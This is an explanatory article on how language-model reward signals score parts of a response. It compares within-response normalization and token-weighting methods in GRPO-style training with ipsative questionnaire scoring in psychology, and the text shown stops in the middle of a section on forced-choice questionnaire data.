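# Relative and absolute scoring of the parts of a response in reward signals for language models

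## How parts of a response are scored

A reward signal for a language model is a number, or a list of numbers, that rates text the model has written. Developers use these ratings in training to make highly rated text more likely. They also use them after training, for instance in best-of-n sampling, where a system generates n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The simplest signal is a single number for the whole response. Many recent methods also score its parts, which may be tokens (words or pieces of words), reasoning steps, sentences or longer spans. We call each scored part a segment.

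Segment scores can be relative or absolute. Within-response normalization rescales each score using only the other scores in the same response, so the result shows only how a segment compares with the others in that response. An absolute score, such as a well-estimated probability that the response will end in a correct answer, has the same meaning in every response. Normalization removes the level of a response, meaning how good its segments are overall. Researchers disagree about whether that loss matters, and psychologists who build questionnaires have argued for decades over a version of the same problem.

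### From one reward to thousands of tokens

An outcome reward is one score for the whole response, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they do not identify which reasoning step caused the success or failure. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step instead. PRMs were first used in mathematics, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes their use in code, robotics and software agents.

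A process reward model (PRM) is usually trained to predict a label, such as correct or incorrect, for each step of a sample solution (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert adds that a correct step is not necessarily on the right path. A critic, also called a value function, estimates from a partial response how well the whole response will turn out. A valid line of algebra that does not lead toward a solution should therefore get a high score from such a PRM and a low score from a good critic.

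Training turns scores into changes in the model through the policy gradient. In Lambert's notation its core is

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token aₜ after the text so far, sₜ, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term makes that token more likely. Ψₜ is a number for how good the token was. Training makes the token more likely if Ψₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nearly all of the debate over segment scores is about what to use for Ψₜ.

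The usual choice is an advantage, which is how much better a response or action did than some baseline. Subtracting a suitable baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) get the baseline from a critic, itself a large language model that developers must train alongside the main one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

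advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four responses is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct response then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

Every token in the correct response then gets the same 1.73. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for the case where the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. GRPO can separate good responses from bad ones, but not the good and bad tokens within a response.

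Giving every part of a response the same score is a crude approximation for a short answer and a much worse one for a long answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this credit assignment problem, puts responses at around 500 tokens for easy mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A single wrong tool call on the third turn then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. This is why researchers are interested in scoring segments and in how to put those scores on a scale.

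### Ipsative and normative scores

Raymond Cattell coined the word "ipsative" in 1944, from the Latin for "self", to describe measurements that have meaning only relative to one person (Abdi, 2022, *Ipsative Data*). *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) used a stricter definition that is easier to check, in which scores are ipsative if they add up to the same constant for every person. Normative scores, by contrast, can be compared between people.

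Ipsative scores often come from forced-choice questionnaires, in which people rank statements against each other instead of rating each one. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, give a block of four statements about relaxing easily, taking care over detail, enjoying work with others and setting high standards. The respondent marks the statement most like them, which earns 2 points for its trait, and the one least like them, which earns 0. The other two earn 1 point each. Someone who picks detail as most like them and working with others as least gets 1, 2, 0 and 1. The total is always 4, whichever statements a person picks.

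Some people agree with everything, some avoid the ends of a rating scale, and a manager who likes an employee may rate everything about that employee highly. A forced choice removes much of this bias because nobody can endorse all four statements. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples, found that the degree of ipsativity varies considerably between test designs. The block above, scored in the traditional way, is the most ipsative case.

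Relative scoring can give very different people the same scores. In Abdi's example, two people rank three occupations in the same order, though one would love all three jobs and the other would dread them all. Relative scoring can also reverse comparisons between people. Clemans worked through an example of ten fictitious students with four attributes each, on a scale where the average is 50. Student 2 scored 58 on the first attribute and student 10 scored 50. Clemans then added a constant to each student's four scores, chosen so that they summed to 100, which left student 2 with 23.5 on the first attribute and student 10 with 29.2. Student 2 fell behind only because their scores on the other attributes were higher overall than student 10's.

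These results concern people and questionnaires. Applying them to reward signals is an inference that substitutes responses for people and segments for traits. The arithmetic still holds, since it does not depend on where the numbers came from. The practical consequences are much less certain to hold, because a training algorithm may never need the comparison an employer makes between two applicants.

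### Two responses, five normalizations

Suppose a PRM scores two three-step responses, giving response A 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and response B 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the scores are accurate, A is sound throughout and B is poor throughout. Any sensible summary of the scores reflects this difference. For example, the mean step score is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the lowest is 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. Five common normalizations have the following effects on these scores.

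| Method | Response A | Response B | Changes to the scores that leave the result the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering (subtract the response's mean) | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | Adding a constant to every score |
| Z-scores (center, then divide by the standard deviation) | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive constant, or both |
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Any increasing transformation |
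| Softmax at temperature 1 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | Adding a constant |
| Dividing by the sum | 0.375, 0.333, 0.292 | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | Multiplying by a positive constant |

The first four methods give A and B identical results because A's scores are B's scores plus 0.6, and all four methods discard a constant added to every score. Softmax divides each score by the temperature, raises e to the power of the result, and then divides by the total of those powers. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same factor, which is e to the power c when the temperature is 1, so the factor cancels. *MetaOPD* (2026), which describes a method for learning token weights, notes this cancellation and points out that, in the extreme case where a response has only one scored token, that token's weight is always exactly 1, however good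 or bad the token is.

Dividing by the sum gives A and B different shares, but the shares don't recover the level of the scores. B, the weaker response, gets the larger top share, 0.500 against 0.375, because 0.3 is three times 0.1 while 0.9 is not much more than 0.7. Anyone who took a bigger share to mean a better step would rank B's top step above A's. Multiplying all of a response's scores by the same factor also leaves its shares unchanged. A third response with scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, half of A's, would get exactly A's shares. Softmax would give it flatter weights than A's, about 0.350, 0.333 and 0.317.

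Z-scores discard both shift and scale, so they magnify small differences. GRPO does the same across responses instead of within them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two groups look alike, although the quality gap in the first is ten times as large. In the paper's test, training improved faster without the division. Ranks discard the most information, and scores of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 would get the same ranks as A.

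All five methods meet the constant-sum definition of ipsative scores. The scores sum to 0 for centering and z-scores, and to 1 for softmax and division by the sum. For ranks without ties, the sum depends only on the number of segments.

### Three designs

The effect of losing the level depends on what else goes into the signal. The simplest design uses only relative scores. In *TOPReward*, a robotics paper, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) score segments that are stretches of video. They show a model the beginning of a robot's attempt at a task and record the log-probability that the model gives to the word "True" as a verdict on whether the task is complete, then repeat this for longer and longer stretches. They rescale the scores within each attempt to draw progress curves, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest close to 1. This rescaling would turn both A and B into roughly 1,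 0.5 and 0. They use the unnormalized log-probabilities to detect success.

On 279 robot attempts, 150 of them successful, the success score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A rival method using the same underlying model reached 0.728. It judged each attempt only by how well the progress estimates followed the order of the frames. The gap is consistent with the algebra, since a failed attempt can also look steadily better from frame to frame. But the rival method also gets its estimates differently, by asking the model to write out numbers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to losing the absolute level of progress.

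In a second design, relative weights multiply an outcome advantage. *ARCA* (2026) uses nonnegative token weights that sum to one. More often the weights average 1 within each response, and are called mean-one weights here. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, build theirs from a softmax multiplied by the number of tokens. Because the weights are positive and average 1, they redistribute the advantage within the response without changing its sign or mean. *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) justifies the same constraint on the grounds that a verifier (an automatic check of the answer) should determine whether training reinforces or suppresses a response, and token scores should only divide up the credit.

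Suppose A ends in a correct answer, B ends in a wrong one, and the two make up a GRPO group. Their advantages are +1 and −1. Multiplying the softmax weights by three gives 1.10, 1.00 and 0.90 for both responses. Multiplying these by the advantages gives A's steps +1.10, +1.00 and +0.90, and B's steps −1.10, −1.00 and −0.90. This restores the difference between the responses that normalization removed, but it gives B's best step the largest penalty. Hu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the scores by the advantage before the softmax. With a temperature of 1, and the step scores used in place of their gradient-based ones, B's steps would get −0.90, −1.00 and −1.10. The two signals can also be added instead of multiplied. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) copies the outcome reward to every step, combines it with the step's own score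 and then centers the result.

The third design ties relative scores to an anchor, a reference point with the same value in every response. Suppose A and B each have an extra step that always scores 0.5, and the other steps are measured from it instead of from the response's own mean. A's scores become +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2, and B's become −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. Even a softmax reflects the level if it includes the anchor, whose share of the total is 0.198 in A and 0.310 in B.

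Existing work on anchors mostly concerns whole responses, so applying it to steps is an extrapolation. *RRC* (2026) describes a method that scores a response by how many of a small set of fixed responses it beats. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show why some kind of anchor is necessary if comparisons are the only data. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. If the model also estimates how much people disagree, comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards either. Fang and colleagues prove that two fixed quality thresholds, with data on how often responses exceed each, are enough to determine both the constant and the scale.

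### Three views

One view is that relative weights are enough, because the outcome reward already measures how good the whole response is, and segment scores, whether from a model's attention patterns or any other source, only need to show which parts deserve the credit. A second view is that segments need critics that give absolute, calibrated scores (predictions of 0.8 come true about 80% of the time), because search, selection and much of training depend on comparing one response with another. A third view is that comparisons are acceptable, and may even be more reliable than ratings, as long as they are tied to a fixed reference point.

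## The case for relative weights inside a response

Normalizing the step scores of responses A and B makes the scores identical, but the outcome reward still marks A as correct and B as wrong. The outcome reward often comes from a more reliable source than the step scores, such as a program that checks the answer. On this view, normalization discards only information that the outcome reward already provides more reliably, and the segment weights only need to distribute the credit or blame within each response.

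Relative weights also don't require anyone to label steps as correct or incorrect, because they usually come from quantities that the model or an existing reward model can compute. Centering and softmax also keep the weights the same if a scorer's output drifts by the same amount for every token. A bad scorer can still assign credit to the wrong tokens, but positive weights keep it from turning the reward for a correct answer into a penalty.

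Ipsative questionnaire scores, which rate each of a person's traits relative to that person's other traits, distort comparisons between people. Relative weights may avoid this problem because a training algorithm does not have to rank one response's weights against another's, although this is an inference from questionnaires. The algorithm does add up the weighted gradients from all the responses, so weights that average 1 within each response still change what the model learns.

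### Sharing out a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores as rewards. In the standard setup, the last token gets the whole reward. Two papers from 2024 spread the reward over the response instead.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a response's score among its tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which are the proportions in which the model draws on each token when it computes the score. The method takes the weights from the last layer, averages them over its attention heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. Each token's reward is its weight times the response's score. If a three-token response scores 0.8 and the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the tokens get 0.40, 0.16 and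 0.24. Developers can also mix these rewards with the original reward at the last token.

Chan and colleagues argue that this attention-based credit leaves the best policy unchanged, citing a theorem about potential-based shaping, which covers extra rewards equal to the change in some function of the text so far. Their function is the total reward times the attention weights up to that point. The theorem doesn't fit exactly, because when the model samples at random, the text so far doesn't determine the total reward. The conclusion still holds for a simpler reason: the token rewards always add up to the original reward, or to a fixed multiple of it, so the same responses have the highest totals. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three test scenarios, including dialogue.

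Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead set each token's reward to the change it makes in the reward model's score. They score every prefix of the response and subtract each score from the next. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the reward model gives 0.1 to the prompt alone and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first, second and third tokens. The token rewards are then 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3. They add up to 0.7, the full response's score minus the prompt's. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best.

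RED can penalize a token inside a good response, as it does with the second token here, whereas attention-based credit gives every token the same sign as the total. RED's token rewards have no fixed sum, so they aren't ipsative, and a better response still gets more in total. RED fits this view because the score of the whole response sets the total, and RED only divides it. Its weak point is the prefix scores, which are extrapolations because developers train reward models to compare complete responses.

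Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering, summarization, and a task that rewards being both helpful and harmless, with LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as base models. On question answering, RED had the highest reward scores and win rates with all three models, and GPT-4 also rated its answers highest. It improved PPO more than it improved RLOO, a method that, like GRPO, compares several responses instead of training a critic. Attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO in the same test. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't fully capture what the reward model is crediting. They developed a rival method, but their result still suggests that a token can attract a reward model's attention without deserving much of the reward.

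### Sharing out an advantage

Most of the 2026 methods multiply a GRPO advantage by a weight for each token, and each weight affects only its own token. Dividing a reward among tokens has a less local effect in PPO, where a token's credit includes the rewards of the tokens that come after it.

Several of these methods are for models that reason about images. In a geometry solution, a token that reads an angle off the diagram probably matters more than the word "therefore". Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought*, look for such tokens by comparing the model's internal representation of each token with its representations of the image. They call their method Perception-Exploration Policy Optimization (PEPO). It combines this visual similarity with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about which token to write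 next:

wₜ = T · softmax((1 + α tanh gₜ) · vₜ)

T is the number of tokens, and vₜ is the token's visual similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the response. PEPO computes gₜ by adding vₜ to the token's entropy, rescaled the same way, and subtracting the response's mean. The constant α sets how much gₜ matters. Multiplying by vₜ at the end keeps the method from boosting tokens that are uncertain but unrelated to the image.

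PEPO then mixes the weights with uniform credit. Each token's advantage is [(1 − λ) + λwₜ] times the response's advantage, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The redistribution is fairly gentle. With α at 0 and λ at 1, the most visual token in a response gets e (about 2.7) times the weight of the least visual one.

PEPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four geometry, mathematics and logic datasets by 4.06 points over GRPO, based on the averages in the results table (the text gives 3.67). Visual similarity accounts for most of this, since the gain was still 3.53 points with α at zero. The gradual start also mattered. In a separate comparison on Geometry3K, PEPO scored 22.80 with it and 19.80 without it, compared with 19.00 for GRPO. Gains on other tasks ranged from 0.86 points for locating objects in images to 5.32 for classifying aircraft from a few examples.

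Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measure each token's dependence on the image more directly in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. Their method, Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), runs the model a second time with the image hidden and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. It compresses these values with a logarithm and rescales them within the response, so that the least dependent token gets 0 and the most dependent gets almost exactly 1. PGPO converts scores below a threshold of 0.4 to weights between 0 and 1 and scores above it to weights between 1 and 3, then rescales the weights to average 1.

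Four tokens with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 would first get weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3. These add up to 4.5, so PGPO multiplies each by 4/4.5, which gives 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67. The token that relies least on the image always gets a weight of zero, even when every token in the response relies heavily on the image.

PGPO's headline gain of 18.7% is close to the percentage-point difference between the trained models and the same models before reinforcement learning, and most of that difference comes from the training itself. Against DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that weights every token equally, PGPO gained about 2 points on both Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its lead over VPPO, which filters out updates from tokens that don't depend on the image, was 0.6 to 0.7 points. The second pass added about 10% to training time, but DAPO gained almost nothing from the same extra time.

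### The zero-mean baseline

Ye and colleagues justify the final rescaling with an argument about GRPO's baseline. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, as in the earlier group of four, where the correct response had an advantage of 1.73 and the other three had −0.58 each. Suppose PGPO skipped the rescaling, and the weights averaged 1.5 in the correct response and 0.8 in the other three. The average advantage would then be 2.60 in the correct response and −0.46 in each of the others, and the group's mean would rise from zero to about 0.30.

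In any single update, a positive mean pushes the model toward whatever it happened to sample, right or wrong. Ye and colleagues analyze what happens if a constant μ is the cause, added to the advantage of every response. These pushes cancel on average, so the expected gradient stays the same, but its covariance, which measures the noise, becomes

Cov(μ) = Cov(0) + μ²F + 2μC

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. C is a similar average that also weights each response by its advantage. As μ grows, the squared term dominates, so the noise grows roughly with the square of the shift.

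The proof doesn't quite match the problem, because it adds the same constant to every response's advantage, whereas unnormalized weights multiply each advantage by a different factor. Multiplying also changes the expected gradient, because responses with high average weights count for more. In addition, under the formula, a small shift can reduce the total noise if μ has the right sign. The formula therefore shows that large shifts are harmful, but not that weights have to average exactly 1.

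A more direct reason to discard the level of these particular scores is that it doesn't measure quality. Ye and colleagues found that visual dependence rose steadily during PGPO training, and visual similarity also rose in the PEPO experiments. If the raw scores multiplied the advantages, the updates would grow with them, much as if the learning rate were gradually increasing. The level does carry some information, since correct responses in the PEPO analysis tended to have higher visual similarity than incorrect ones. But the answer checker measures correctness directly, so training loses little by ignoring this rougher indicator.

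### Adapters, learned weights and memories

*ARCA* identifies important tokens when a model is trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. The paper argues that familiar signals, such as how surprising a token was, mostly reflect the frozen model. ARCA instead weights each token by how much the model's last hidden state at that token changes when the adapter is turned on.

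ARCA spread credit over more tokens than the other signals did. Its credit was about as concentrated as if 33% of the tokens had shared it equally, compared with 5% to 7% when the signal was surprise, drops in entropy, or divergence from the original model. But this didn't produce better answers. After 100 training steps on Qwen3-1.7B, equal weights solved 62.0% of 200 held-out mathematics problems, ARCA solved 59.0% (six fewer problems), and weighting by surprise solved 52.0%. With four attempts per problem, ARCA solved one more problem than equal weights. Each method had only one training run, so neither difference between ARCA and equal weights means much.

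Most of these methods start from a guess about which tokens matter, but *MetaOPD* learns the weights. It applies to on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own responses and a larger teacher supplies a training signal for every token. A small network turns 74 features of each token, including how confident both models were, into a score. MetaOPD subtracts the response's mean score, limits the result so that the final weights stay between 0.6 and 1.67, and rescales the weights to average 1. It then makes a trial update to the student and checks how well the updated student predicts reference solutions. It uses the result to train the weighting network and discards the trial update before making the real one.

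Because a constant added to every score cancels out, the network can't learn to give a whole response more weight. Its training signal is also relative, so a token can lose weight even when training on it more would help the student, if training more on its neighbors would help more. Still, the learned weights beat equal ones by about 2 points with both student sizes. In an early test that tracked loss on reference solutions, random weights did about as well as equal ones, so uneven weights alone don't explain the improvement. MetaOPD has no outcome reward, however. The teacher's token-by-token signal supplies the level instead, so the method is weaker evidence that an outcome reward is enough.

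*MEMCALIB* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains assistants to use stored facts about a user properly. The training data specify whether each fact should have no influence on the answer, have limited influence, or control an important conclusion. A language model judges how much influence each fact actually had. The method, MemCalib-RL, sorts the facts into nine groups by intended and actual influence and computes a separate advantage for each group.

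MemCalib-RL finds the tokens responsible by removing a group's facts from the prompt and measuring how much the probability of each token in the same response changes. Credit for using a fact correctly, or blame for using it too much, goes to tokens that the fact made more likely. Blame for using it too little goes to tokens that the fact made less likely. The method turns these changes into multipliers between 0 and 4 that average 1, then mixes them with uniform credit. On Qwen3-8B, a mix of 75% multipliers and 25% uniform credit worked best.

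MemCalib-RL also has two safeguards that use more than relative scores. It returns to uniform credit when no token's probability changes by more than a fixed threshold, so it doesn't magnify meaningless differences. It does the same when a group's reward and advantage have opposite signs. For example, a response might use several facts correctly but have a negative advantage because other responses to the same prompt used more. Without this second safeguard, the multipliers would direct the largest penalties at the tokens that had used the facts well.

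A human annotator checked where the credit went in 160 cases. Sentences the annotator marked as irrelevant contained 48.0% of the tokens but received 24.7% of the credit, while key sentences contained 34.6% and received 61.9%. This is good evidence that the weights put credit in the right places, but the weights depend on far more labeling than the other methods. The benchmark has labels for more than 234,000 facts, which language models produced.

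### The size of the gains

The table compares MetaOPD and each advantage-weighting method with the closest method that gives every token equal weight. For MemCalib-RL, that is GDPO, which also computes a separate advantage for each group of facts. The scores come from different tests, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Model | What the weights measure | Equal weights | Token weights |
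|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPO with GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Visual similarity and uncertainty | 32.64 | 36.70 |
| PEPO with DAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Visual similarity and uncertainty | 36.18 | 36.63 |
| PEPO with GRPO | InternVL3-2B | Visual similarity and uncertainty | 33.74 | 37.25 |
| PEPO with DAPO | InternVL3-2B | Visual similarity and uncertainty | 32.51 | 37.66 |
| PGPO with GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Dependence on the image | 43.77 | 44.73 |
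| PGPO with DAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Dependence on the image | 43.84 | 46.00 |
| PGPO with DAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Dependence on the image | 52.69 | 54.70 |
| ARCA | Qwen3-1.7B | Effect of the adapter | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| MetaOPD | Qwen3-0.6B | Usefulness for learning | 15.97 | 17.96 |
| MetaOPD | Qwen3-1.7B | Usefulness for learning | 25.07 | 27.32 |
| MemCalib-RL | Qwen3-8B | Effect of stored facts | 72.25 | 79.54 |
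| MemCalib-RL | Ministral-3-8B | Effect of stored facts | 76.98 | 79.00 |
| MemCalib-RL | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effect of stored facts | 79.39 | 81.12 |

Token weights helped in every row except ARCA's, most often by about 2 points. The gains depend heavily on the baseline and the model. PEPO's 4-point gain on Qwen2.5-VL-3B shrinks to less than half a point when compared with DAPO, and MemCalib-RL's large gain on Qwen3-8B is much smaller on the other two models. Every model except Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the benefit for larger models is unclear.

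The weights in the table measure how much a token had to do with an image, an adapter or a stored fact, or how useful it was for learning, but none directly measures whether the token was right or wrong. Giving more credit to the tokens that used the image seems reasonable in a correct response, but in a wrong response the same weights can penalize the wrong tokens. Ye and colleagues found, in captions for 5,000 images, that words for objects the model had invented depended less on the image than words for objects that were there. If the same holds in reasoning, PGPO would tend to shrink the penalty for an invented object and increase it for an accurate reading of the image.

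An experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests how much the direction of a token's change in probability can matter. On Qwen3-8B, a version of MemCalib-RL that used only the size of the change scored 74.70, which was 2.45 points above GDPO, while the full method gained 7.29 points. The gap was smaller when they gave one weight to each sentence, with scores of 76.59 without the direction and 78.18 with it. The method needs the judge's verdict on whether the model used a fact too much or too little to determine which direction to look for, and a relative score can't supply that verdict.

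## The case against scores that must add up to a constant

Methods that train a model with relative weights usually have another signal, such as an outcome reward, that supplies the overall level the weights leave out. A traditional forced-choice questionnaire has no such signal. Everyone's scores add up to the same total, yet employers use them to compare applicants. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon saw this problem before Cattell coined the word "ipsative". In the 1931 manual for their *Study of Values*, which Clemans quotes, they warned that the strongest value of a generally apathetic person may be weaker than the weakest value of someone who cares intensely about everything.

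Clemans (1966) worked out the algebra of scores that must add up to a constant. Hicks (1970), Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn (1988), Closs (1996) and Meade (2004) used data to illustrate the problems with such scores. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares group the objections into four distortions, which affect what a score means, how traits seem to relate to each other, how well traits seem to predict anything else, and how reliable the test seems to be. Applying these objections to reward signals is still an inference.

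### What a score means

A questionnaire usually measures several traits, and psychologists call the set of statements about one trait a scale. Suppose a person has an absolute score x on each of k scales, standardized so that the average person scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The simplest way to make these scores ipsative is to subtract the person's own mean, x̄, from each:

yᵢ = xᵢ − x̄

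Each person's new scores add up to zero, so nobody can score above zero on everything. Forced choice fixes the total differently but has the same consequences.

Hicks gave the example of a group of scientists with a low average on an aesthetic scale. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain that the average may be low only because the scientists' theoretical interests are very strong. It is therefore not evidence that scientists care less about beauty than other people do.

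Ipsative scoring can even make a constant attribute appear to vary. In Clemans's example of ten fictitious students, one of the four attributes was the same for everyone because all ten were first-year graduate students. In ipsative form, this attribute varied more than any other, with a standard deviation of 7.29, while none of the others exceeded 3.65. All of that variation came from the other three attributes, so a student who did well on those got a low score on the constant one.

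Clemans then left out the constant attribute and recalculated the scores on the other three. The new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.71, 0.68 and 0.34. A person's standing on one trait can therefore change because the test maker added or removed a scale for something else.

The scales also need equal spread before anyone subtracts the mean. When Clemans doubled the standard deviation of one attribute and halved that of another, the narrowed attribute's new ipsative scores had a correlation of −0.57 with its old ones. Rescaling the scores afterward can't repair this. The makers of a forced-choice test can't easily check for the problem, because they never see the absolute scores behind people's choices.

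### Correlations that have to cancel out

Covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If a person's scores always add up to the same total, the total doesn't vary, so its covariance with any single scale is zero. Written out for one scale, this gives

Var(yᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 0

A scale's variance is positive if people differ on it at all, so its covariances with the other scales must add up to a negative number. If all k scales have the same variance, the average correlation between them is

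r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

Clemans proved that if every pair of traits has the same correlation, every pair of ipsative scores has a correlation of exactly −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of scales. This is −1 for two scales, −0.5 for three and about −0.03 for 30. The formula depends only on the number of scales, so the result is the same whether the original correlation was 0 or 0.9.

Clemans also calculated the effect on real data from 129 students who entered the University of Washington in 1953 and had taken six tests. Only one of the 15 pairs of tests had a negative correlation before the conversion, but 11 did afterwards. The correlation between vocabulary and mathematics fell from 0.34 to −0.44. Anyone who saw only the second number would wrongly conclude that students with larger vocabularies tended to be worse at mathematics.

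A fixed total also makes one scale redundant, because anyone who knows the total and all but one of the scores can work out the last. The correlation matrix therefore has no inverse, which rules out maximum likelihood factor analysis, a standard way of finding a few underlying traits that explain many correlations. Dropping a scale makes the matrix invertible but doesn't recover the missing information. Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, used an artificial example to show that factor-analyzing ipsative data as if they were normative gives misleading results, although corrected methods exist for some kinds of ipsative data. Van Geert, Orhon and colleagues (2016), in *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment*, quote a broader warning from Hicks, which rules out all "statistical procedures which assume that independent dimensions are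 involved".

Principal component analysis, which summarizes scores with a few weighted combinations, can be run on ipsative data, but it tends to produce combinations that set one group of traits against another. Clemans's algebra suggests that this happens because subtracting each person's mean does nearly the same thing as removing the first centroid, which approximates the strongest pattern that the scores share. In the student data, the two procedures left covariances that differed by at most 0.05.

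### Predicting something outside the test

Employers and universities mostly want test scores to predict something else, such as grades or sales. Call that outcome v. The fixed total has no covariance with v either, so

Σ Cov(yᵢ, v) = Cov(Σ yᵢ, v) = 0

A score's criterion validity is its correlation with an outcome. Ipsative scores, which add up to the same total for everyone, can't show that every trait on a test helps people do a job, because the scores' covariances with job performance must sum to zero. If the scores are standardized and each person's mean is then subtracted, each covariance equals the trait's original correlation with the outcome minus the average of those correlations across all traits, so a trait that helps less than average looks harmful.

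In Clemans's student data, the six tests had an average correlation of 0.32 with students' grade average over two years. The correlation for mathematics was 0.31, slightly below that average, and converting the scores to ipsative form changed it to −0.02. The correlation for mechanical knowledge went from −0.02, almost no relationship with grades, to −0.37, which made it the strongest predictor of the six.

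Using all six tests together doesn't solve the problem. The multiple correlation, which measures how well the best weighted combination predicts grades, was 0.59 for the original scores and 0.47 for the ipsative ones. The original vocabulary and social studies tests each did better alone, at 0.49 and 0.53. Clemans's formula for the loss is

R²(ipsative) = R² − (Σβᵢ)² / S

The β terms are the best weights for predicting the outcome from the original scores, and S is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of those scores' correlation table. For the students this gives 0.349 − 0.128 = 0.221, whose square root is 0.47. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the weights add up to zero, in which case the best prediction depends only on the differences between a person's scores and not on their level.

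For these students, the level could add a lot to the prediction of grades. Clemans's correlations imply that the simple average of the six tests correlated 0.48 with grades, slightly better than the best combination of the scores left after subtracting that average.

Dropping any one of the six ipsative scores left the multiple correlation at exactly 0.47. Clemans illustrated this with an imaginary researcher who uses the *Study of Values* to select candidates for the ministry. Even if the religious scale is the best single predictor, the researcher can leave it out without lowering the multiple correlation, because the other five scores determine it.

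### Why reliability is hard to estimate

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. Coefficient alpha, the usual estimate, is based on how consistently people answer different statements about the same trait. It assumes that people with more of a trait tend to score higher on each statement about it, and that the errors in different answers are independent.

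Traditional scoring of forced choices breaks both assumptions. A careful person may rank a statement about detail first in one block and last in another, because the other statements in the second block fit them even better. Both answers are honest and consistent with the same degree of care, but the scoring treats them as contradictory. The errors aren't independent either, since mistakenly choosing one statement takes points from the others in its block.

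Psychologists disagree about the direction of the resulting bias. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, Johnson and colleagues thought the usual reliability estimates were too high for ipsative tests, while other researchers thought alpha was too low for tests with many scales. Meade doubted that other conventional reliability statistics were suitable either. Reliability figures therefore need more caution for ipsative scores than for ratings.

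### Ratings and choices from the same people

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested these predictions on the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, which measures 16 traits relevant to sales and customer service jobs. It has 128 statements in 32 blocks of four. People rate each statement in a block from 1 to 5, then mark the one most like them and the one least like them. Because the same people judge the same statements in both formats, the comparison is fairer than it would be with two different tests.

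The main sample was 610 people from nine organizations, most of whom worked in sales or customer service. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares measured job performance in a separate sample of 219 call center workers, using the size of their incentive bonuses, which depended on several measures of performance. All 16 traits were supposed to help performance.

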